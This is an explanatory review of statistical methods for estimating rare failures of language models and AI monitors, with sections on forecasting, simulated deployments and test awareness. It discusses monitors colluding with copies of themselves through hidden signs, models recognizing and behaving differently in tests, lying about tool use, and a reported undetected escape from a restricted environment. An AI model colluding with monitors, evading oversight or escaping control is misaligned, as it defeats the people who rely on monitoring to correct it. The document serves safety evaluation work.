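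However, importance sampling tends to return zero when the search finds no example of the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random gives the right probability immediately, but importance sampling would never find a case to count. They also tried fitting a distribution to a model's internal numbers and extrapolating it, which needs no example of the failure. This beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

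Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply the samples if the tester can compute the ratios. This is rarely possible for a human red team, because nobody knows how probable its attempts are in real use. When a model writes the attempts, its token probabilities provide the missing numbers.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate much lower rates in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, using a training signal that needs no examples of it. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting with the most reliable reference rates, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate, 95%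 of the estimates for these events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average. That is precise enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to show that a new monitor is twice as good as the old one.

### Extrapolating between two models

Instead of correcting for the difference between two models, a developer can follow how the failure rate changes between them. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, did this with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses requests. A model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri blend the scores of the two models:

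$$z_\alpha=\alpha\,z_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{altered}}$$

The blend ranges from the altered model at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. They found that once the rate of harmful answers is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. So they measure the rate at values of α where harmful answers are still common enough to count, fit a line and extend it to α = 1.

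If the rate of harmful answers were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, and kept falling tenfold with each step of 0.1, it would be 1 in 100,000 for the original model (α = 1). But extrapolating this way magnifies small errors. With 100 samples at α = 0.7, chance could easily produce two harmful answers instead of one, and the estimate would then be 1 in 6,300. Pernice and Aranguri fit more than two points when they can, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

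They tested the method on HarmBench requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 samples. The task was to separate requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from those that produced none. The method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. That saving applies to sorting requests by risk and may not extend to estimating their failure rates accurately.

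The method also beat importance sampling in this test. But Pernice and Aranguri drew every answer for that comparison from the altered model. They did not use the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the two models close, so a better proposal distribution might have narrowed the gap.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to any test with a pass or fail result, including a whole red-teaming procedure. A developer could then blend a monitor with a version trained to collude, and measure how the pass rate falls as the share of the colluding version shrinks. The result would be informative only if the straight line continued all the way to the real monitor. The line gives a positive rate even for a monitor that never colludes, and the method could miss a monitor that colludes only in response to a particular sign from its copy.

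### Climbing toward severe failures

Some failures have degrees, and a tester can approach the severe ones through the milder ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RARETRAP. It needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The statistical technique, *subset simulation*, defines a series of events *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub>, …, *F*<sub>m</sub>, each more severe than the last and contained in it. The probability of the most severe event is then a product of larger probabilities:

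$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

Eshra and colleagues looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing time. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to those prompts to produce 900 more whose responses also met that threshold. The longest tenth of responses in the new set were all at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth in the next round were all at least 8,118. In the final set, about 335 of 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response that long.

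The researchers tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 200 to 3,700 responses per estimate. The lowest failure rate they estimated was about 1 in 4,300. They checked four of the settings against ordinary sampling, and each time the average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim to have shown that the estimates are accurate for rates lower than those they checked.

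The rates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. RARETRAP draws them from a random process based on the vocabulary of a chosen language model, so they don't resemble ordinary messages. For one Nvidia model, changing the source lowered the estimated rate of overlong responses from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the results as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

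This method would suit a monitor that scores each action for suspicion, because a tester could search for harmful actions with lower and lower scores until one scored low enough to be approved. Like other adaptive tests, the method is probably better at finding honest misses than deliberate collusion, which may produce no near misses to guide the search.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing a response. At several points, the method groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies some responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the others. Each response carries a share of the total probability, and the method adjusts these shares so that each group's total stays the same. The original model writes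 all the text, so the tester doesn't need to calculate the ratio of two models' probabilities for it. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the developer changes the definition of failure, the tester can rescore the same responses.

### Learning which inputs cause failures

When failures cluster in certain inputs, testers can learn to concentrate on those inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied three models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

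The study used the *cross-entropy method*, which builds a proposal distribution in rounds. It starts by sampling every version of a problem equally often. After each round, it raises the probability of the names and numbers that occur in the versions the model got wrong, using importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling in earlier rounds. After ten rounds, the final proposal supplies the samples for an importance-sampling estimate.

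For the same precision, the reduction in samples ranged from none to 156-fold. The 156-fold reduction came from a single problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the largest for any other combination of model and problem was 17-fold. Reductions were largest when the researchers took a majority vote over many answers, because voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. Kim and colleagues also reported only estimates whose 99% intervals had contained the true rate about 99% of the time in repeated tests. They could check this because they had already run the models on all the versions, but a developer who doesn't know the true failure rate could not.

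A red team could describe harmful actions by variables such as the kind of harm, the length of the log and the position of the action in it, then use the method to find the combinations that a monitor tends to miss. The method learns from failures, so if the early rounds contain none, the proposal never changes and the test is ordinary sampling. When a million samples contain no failures, Kim and colleagues report the usual exact binomial bound. The method would also miss collusion that depended on something the variables don't describe, such as whether the action came from a copy of the monitor.

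### Sampling an agent and its monitor together

Importance sampling can include that dependence if the developer runs altered versions of both models together. Angell and colleagues extend their formula to a conversation by multiplying the ratios for each of the model's messages. With two models, the weight of a whole run is the product of both models' ratios:

$$w=\prod_t\frac{p_A(a_t\mid\text{history})}{q_A(a_t\mid\text{history})}\cdot\frac{p_M(m_t\mid\text{history})}{q_M(m_t\mid\text{history})}$$

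Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's message or action at step *t*, and *m*<sub>t</sub> is the monitor's reasoning and verdict. *p* is the probability under the real models, and *q* is the probability under the altered ones. Other programs' responses are equally likely under both, so their probabilities cancel out.

In the earlier example, an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor approves 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. The altered agent attempts harm in half of its tasks, and the altered monitor approves half of the attempts. In the simplest case, each model's ratio for a harmful run is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the two ratios multiply to 4 in a million. About 250 of 1,000 runs would end in harm, which gives an estimate of 1 in a million with a typical error of about 5%. Ruling out that rate with ordinary trials would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

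This multiplication doesn't require the two models to fail independently. The monitor's ratio uses its probability of approving the action the agent took, given everything the monitor had read up to that point. If the monitor were lenient toward its copy, that probability would be higher, and so would the estimate. Unlike red-team trials, the method could also measure how often the agent attempts harm in the tested situations.

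The trouble is length. An importance weight multiplies one ratio per token, and Yang and colleagues warn that even modest differences at each token can accumulate until the weights are extremely uneven. A few runs then dominate the average. As a rough model, let the logarithm of each token's ratio vary independently with a standard deviation of *s*. Over *T* tokens, its variance adds up to *s*²*T*, and *n* runs are worth about

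$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,e^{-s^2T}$$

equally weighted ones. If the ratios typically vary by 10% per token, 1,000 runs of 100 tokens are worth about 370 runs. At 500 tokens they are worth about 7, and at 1,000 tokens less than one. An agent that works for hours writes far more than that, and the monitor's reasoning adds to the total.

The product has fewer factors if the developer alters the models for only a small part of each run. If the red team scripts the harmful action, the product includes only the monitor's ratio. If the monitor gives a one-word verdict without reasoning first, the developer doesn't need importance sampling, because the model computes the probability of "approve" on each attempt. Averaging that probability over 300 attempts gives an estimate even if the monitor rejects all 300. If the monitor reasons first, its verdict depends on what it writes, so the developer has to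 sample the reasoning.

### Why an estimate near zero is not an upper bound

A proposal that fails often can still miss the way the real model fails. In the earlier example, suppose the less safe model gives harmful answer A 49.9% of the time and B only 0.1% of the time. B makes up four fifths of the real model's harmful answers, but 100 samples from this proposal contain no B about 90% of the time. The estimate is then about 1 in 5,000, which is five times too low. The calculated margin of error is misleadingly small, because every harmful answer in the sample has the same weight. In the remaining cases, B usually appears once, with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 120. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a developer who runs the test once will probably see a rate that is too low.

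Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. It is a serious risk when estimating collusion because less safe variants usually come from removing refusals. A variant made this way might approve a harmful action because it no longer objects to anything. A colluding monitor might reject most harmful actions, but recognize one taken by its copy and write a plausible excuse for approving it. If the less safe variant almost never writes such excuses, the samples will almost never include them, even if they account for most of the real monitor's failures.

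The monitors that Rivera and colleagues trained to collude would probably be better proposals. But each learned to overlook particular kinds of misbehavior, and a monitor that began colluding without being trained to might do so in other ways. Several proposals with different origins would cover more of the ways a monitor could collude, though nobody can list them all.

Extremely low estimates are therefore unreliable as upper limits on the failure rate. Using 1,000 samples from the altered model, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about 5 times in a trillion, a rate too low to confirm practically by sampling the original model directly. Their estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was zero, which means only that the samples added nothing to the sum.

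A developer can keep importance weights from exceeding 2 by tossing a coin before each run and using the original models half the time, because every possible run is then at least half as likely as in real use. Kim and colleagues mix in 10–50% of the original inputs for the same reason. The adjustment by Angell and colleagues instead mixes the models at every token, which rules out infinite weights but allows much larger ones. If the original model's share is 10%, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 10<sup>100</sup>.

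Even with the coin toss, failures that the altered models never produce can show up only in runs that use the original models. If 1,500 of 3,000 runs use the original models and none fails, the 95% upper bound for such failures is about 1 in 500, the same as from 1,500 ordinary clean trials. The altered runs may show that a known kind of collusion is as rare as 1 in a million, but they can't lower the bound for an unknown kind.

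A monitor that recognizes a test raises the same difficulty, since importance sampling estimates its behavior only in the situations it is shown. Wu and Hilton suggest testing over a range of inputs wide enough that every situation in real use has at least a tiny probability of appearing. The dangerous situations might then make up only a very small part of the test, so importance sampling would have to detect extremely low rates without an example found beforehand, which is the case where it is weakest.

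## Forecasting the worst responses of Claude models

A test without failures can still contain near misses. If a monitor catches all 1,000 attempts but had a 1 in 50 chance of approving one particular attempt, a larger set probably contains some that it is more likely to approve. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures among far more queries than they test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on its Claude models.

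### The worst query and the total risk

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a model's response to it shows a particular behavior, such as giving dangerous instructions. Suppose users send *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>. The *worst-query risk* is the largest of these. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior when the model answers each query once:

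$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can be very different. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also 1 in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 50% and all the others have zero, both risks are 50%.

For a monitor, each query is an attempt at harm, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the monitor approves it. The pass rate is the average of these chances over all attempts, and it determines the aggregate risk if the agent makes each attempt once. The attempt most likely to be approved matters more if an agent can find and repeat it. If an attempt has a 1 in 15 chance of approval and nobody reacts to the failures, an agent that tries it ten times has about an even chance of getting at least one approval.

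### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

To forecast the worst-query risk for *n* queries, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Their *Gumbel-tail method* first turns each probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score and 1 in 100 at the tenth highest. The method assumes that among high scores the logarithm of *S* follows a straight line, and fits that line to the ten highest scores:

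$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for ψ gives the forecast for *n* queries, which the last formula turns back into a probability:

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the study of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with training, where a model's error falls as a power law with more computation. Sending more queries and keeping the worst response is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but relying on it should depend on how accurate its forecasts have been.

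Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the scores between them lie on the line. If we write each probability as 10<sup>−*x*</sup>, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries divides *x* by the same number. Here *x* falls from 6 to 4, so that number is 1.5.

| Queries | *x* | Worst-query risk | Basis |
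|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast depends on the slope of the line as well as the highest score. If the tenth-highest probability were 1 in 100,000 instead, the line would be flatter, and the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 110.

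### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 topics involving dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which ignores other ways of giving the same information.

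Their baseline, the *log-normal method*, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors as factors, converted from the paper's logarithms.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a high threshold, average error | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
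| Aggregate risk, average error | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better and errs more often on the side of caution, but its average error is still large, at 50-fold. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 100-fold with 100 queries to about 20-fold with 1,000.

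Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each one contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In some cases no query in the test had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a query in the larger set did. These are the cases in which a developer would most want a warning, and the method predicted 75% of them.

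The method also worked without hostile users. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the gap was smaller, with errors of 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

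### Later tests and extensions

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real messages that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For every model, forecasts from 44 messages were too low at some deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

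Forty-four messages is a small test, and the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of it. Schwarzer and Niekum also forecast from 5,000 messages to 50,000 using five measures, including the offensive-word measure and the length of the response. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the five, including the offensive-word measure. They explain that the line overshoots if scores level off near a maximum and falls short if scores climb faster than a straight line, so a developer can't assume that the forecast is cautious.

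Forecast errors are worst when deployment contains a kind of query that the test lacks. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret. Prompts optimized to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In a harsher version, the test used only the mildest family of attacks, and deployment used only other families. The average squared error rose 4.5-fold, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

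To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But the training set included the rare kinds of failure, so the fix probably wouldn't help with a kind of collusion that nobody has seen. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

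Angell and colleagues improved the measurements that go into such forecasts. Importance sampling let them estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. Instead of fitting a line, they took the share *F*(τ) of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, and calculated the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ:

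$$P(\text{worst of } n>\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions were close, but the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings on both sides of the split. This calculation also can't forecast a probability higher than the highest in the test, since *F* is already 1 there. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining the two ideas by feeding better estimates of each query's probability into Jones and colleagues' method.

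### When a monitor catches everything but some attempts come close

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches them all. The count alone gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the pass rate. Now suppose the developer also measures the monitor's chance of approving each attempt, and the ten highest chances are the same as in the example above, ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

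If the line continues, the pass rate is about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that rate comes from the worst 1 in 1,000 attempts, and a test of 1,000 contains about one of them. Over a million attempts, each made once, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%. A developer who averaged only the 1,000 tested attempts would estimate that chance at about 16%.

The forecast is therefore far lower than the 0.3% bound but higher than an estimate from the tested attempts alone. Unlike the bound, it has no guaranteed error rate. It seems most useful as a warning. If the forecast risk for the worst attempt is rising toward 1 in 15, a developer has a reason to improve the monitor even though no trial failed. A low forecast is weaker evidence, since about a third of the forecasts for Claude models were too low.

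The method needs a graded measure of how close each attempt came to passing. If the monitor reasons before its verdict, the developer has to repeat the review many times to get that measure. Detecting a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing takes around 10,000 reviews per attempt, or 10 million for the whole test. That is more than the 3 million clean trials that would directly rule out a pass rate of 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by abandoning queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, and importance sampling would reduce the effort further.

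The ten highest scores must also belong to the tail that the developer wants to extend. If the monitor's chance of approval is too small to measure for nearly every attempt, the developer can't fit a line. Jones and colleagues had this problem when they sampled whole responses. For some substances, fewer than ten queries had produced any harmful answer after 100 samples each, so they took 500.

Finally, the tested attempts and the later ones must come from the same fixed distribution. They can if a model writes every attempt from the same instructions, as in the Claude experiments, but not if a red team learns from earlier attempts. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, which finds severe failures by shifting toward prompts that work and so doesn't measure how probable those failures were before the shift.

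### Attackers who adapt and monitors that switch

When an attacker adapts, the thousandth attempt may be far more dangerous than a random one, so the number of attempts is no longer a measure of how far along the line the attacker is. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. A developer could treat each campaign as one query and score it by how close it came to success. But a red team that runs 20 campaigns has only 20 scores, and the highest ten are half of them, too large a share to count as a tail.

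The forecast fails in a different way if the monitor switches abruptly. Suppose the monitor follows the line in the example, except that it always approves when it recognizes a sign from its copy, and 1 in 5,000 attempts contains that sign. A test of 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance of containing no signs. The developer would then forecast a pass rate of 1.3 in a million, but the real rate is over 1 in 5,000, about 150 times higher. The near misses come from honest mistakes, so they don't show how often the sign appears.

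The forecast is even worse if the sign never appears in tests, or if the monitor colludes only when it believes it isn't being tested. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount at their extremes if the deployment is large enough. So a close match between typical test attempts and typical real ones is not enough to justify the extrapolation.

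Jones and colleagues propose updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a measure of danger. This would help if real attempts gradually became more dangerous than the tested ones, but it would give no warning of a monitor whose chance of approval jumps from almost zero to almost one when its copy gives the sign.

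## OpenAI's simulated deployments

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use a model that OpenAI has not yet released to replay users' past conversations, so that the tested cases resemble later ones. This works fairly well for common misbehavior in chat, but a monitor's pass rate is much harder to estimate this way.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

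OpenAI researchers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each message and have a new model write the next response. Another model then labels the responses, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehavior. The share of responses with a given label is the predicted rate of that misbehavior. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations to see how close the predictions were.

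OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about using tools. The conversations exclude business accounts, programming agents and anything with an attached file, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

The researchers publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They later improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

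### How accurate the predictions were

When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes (92%), and the existing tests did so for 7 (54%).

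Predicted rates were off by an average factor of 1.75. When the researchers used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average rose to 2.44, though the predictions may still be useful to outside auditors. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real rate |
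|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The results did not support the main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change since the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but not better on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An earlier analysis had looked more favorable (p = 0.20), but it used a miscopied rate for the previous model's invented facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

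The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the prediction was 21 times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations matched, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulated environment. That difference explained most of the largest errors, including this one, so simulating more conversations would have made the prediction more precise without correcting it. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the software in real use, and they have since fixed this. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment.

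### A threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

Another registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior in at least 0.003% of real responses. The researchers derived this threshold from the size of their sample, about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times:

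$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}=\frac{0.05}{10}$$

With *N* = 700,000, the solution is θ = 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. At that rate, a misbehavior would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The zero-failure formula would give 1 in 234,000 for the same sample, but it applies only to a single kind of misbehavior and an audit that catches every case.

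The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, which supports the hypothesis if its assumptions hold. The evidence that the audit works is thin because it comes from one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have found it before release. If the audit recognized only half of all cases and needed ten recognized cases to identify a new kind, the detection threshold would double to 1 in 17,500.

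Even 1 in 35,000 is a high rate for a serious failure. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 286 cases a day. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million; the chance that it would is about 10%.

### Too few attempts in ordinary traffic

Zhao compares the two purposes of testing to driving practice and a driving exam. An instructor repeats the maneuvers a learner finds hard, while an examiner follows a set procedure to judge how the learner drives now. Software engineers call the first kind debug testing and the second acceptance testing. OpenAI's existing prompts are closer to practice and can give a poor idea of real rates. GPT-5.4 did not help with non-violent wrongdoing in response to any of them. Williams and colleagues used the relation between test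 results and real rates for earlier models to convert this result into an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The simulation had predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

Simulating ordinary use may not test a monitor well, because a monitor can fail to stop a harmful action only if the agent attempts one, and ordinary use may contain few attempts. If an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of 10,000 tasks, a sample of 700,000 tasks contains about 70 attempts. Even if the monitor catches them all, the upper bound on its pass rate is 4.2%. If the agent makes an attempt in only one task in a million, the sample has about an even chance of containing none, in which case it gives no bound. At that rate, collecting the 299 attempts needed for a 1% bound would take about 299 million tasks.

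Someone also has to find the attempts. If the developer counts only those the monitor flagged, the measured pass rate is zero however many the monitor let through. A red team avoids both problems, but because it decides how many attempts to make, its results don't show how often the agent would make them.

A developer can combine the two kinds of test. Suppose the agent attempts nothing harmful in 700,000 simulated tasks, and the monitor catches all 300 of the red team's attempts. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error for each test, the upper bounds are 1 harmful attempt per 190,000 tasks and a 1.2% chance that the monitor misses an attempt. Multiplying the two gives less than one successful harmful action per 15 million tasks, with 95% confidence.

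Few developers could defend that number, because it depends on the assumptions that the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in real use, that the judge would notice any attempt, and that the monitor treats the agent's own attempts as it treats the red team's. The last assumption is false if the monitor colludes with a copy of itself.

Importance sampling could reweight the red team's results to match real use, but past traffic may poorly predict the behavior of an agent that chooses when to misbehave. Zhao also warns that reliability estimates don't replace a separate analysis of hazards and threats.

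### When a model recognizes a test

Both tests also lose value if the models can tell that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from acting on that recognition. A model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested can be tested reliably, even if it recognizes every test.

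Williams and colleagues measured how much more often signs of test recognition appear in tests than in real use. GPT-5.2 produced all the responses, and separate copies of it judged whether each conversation looked like a test, whether the model had written in its reasoning that it was being tested, and whether it had reasoned about how someone might be checking or scoring it.

| Sign | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
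|---|---|---|
| Conversation looks like a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model writes that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The last two rows cover only tests of whether models misbehave, because tests of ability rarely prompt such thoughts. The clues were often obvious, such as questions phrased like an exam. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

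Agents are harder to deceive because their tools have to respond convincingly. The researchers used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model was then given a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

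That result may not last. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI now says that each generation of models gets better at recognizing tests, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. Inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, even one built from real conversations.

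A model that recognizes a test may behave worse in it than in real work. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who examined whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones, yet they respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many seem to have misjudged the test's purpose. Those that guessed it correctly succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Developers therefore can't rely on a safety margin to correct test results, because the results can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

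On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). It finds that many of the properties that make AI models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

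In the least protected setting of another test, Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to act in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave a restricted environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. For earlier models, fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded undetected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

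Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing may also recognize a test without writing that down, so counts of evaluation awareness based on written reasoning are probably too low.

Anthropic instead examined its models' internal activity. cheema cites Anthropic's finding that this activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, and readers need that information to correct a test's results.

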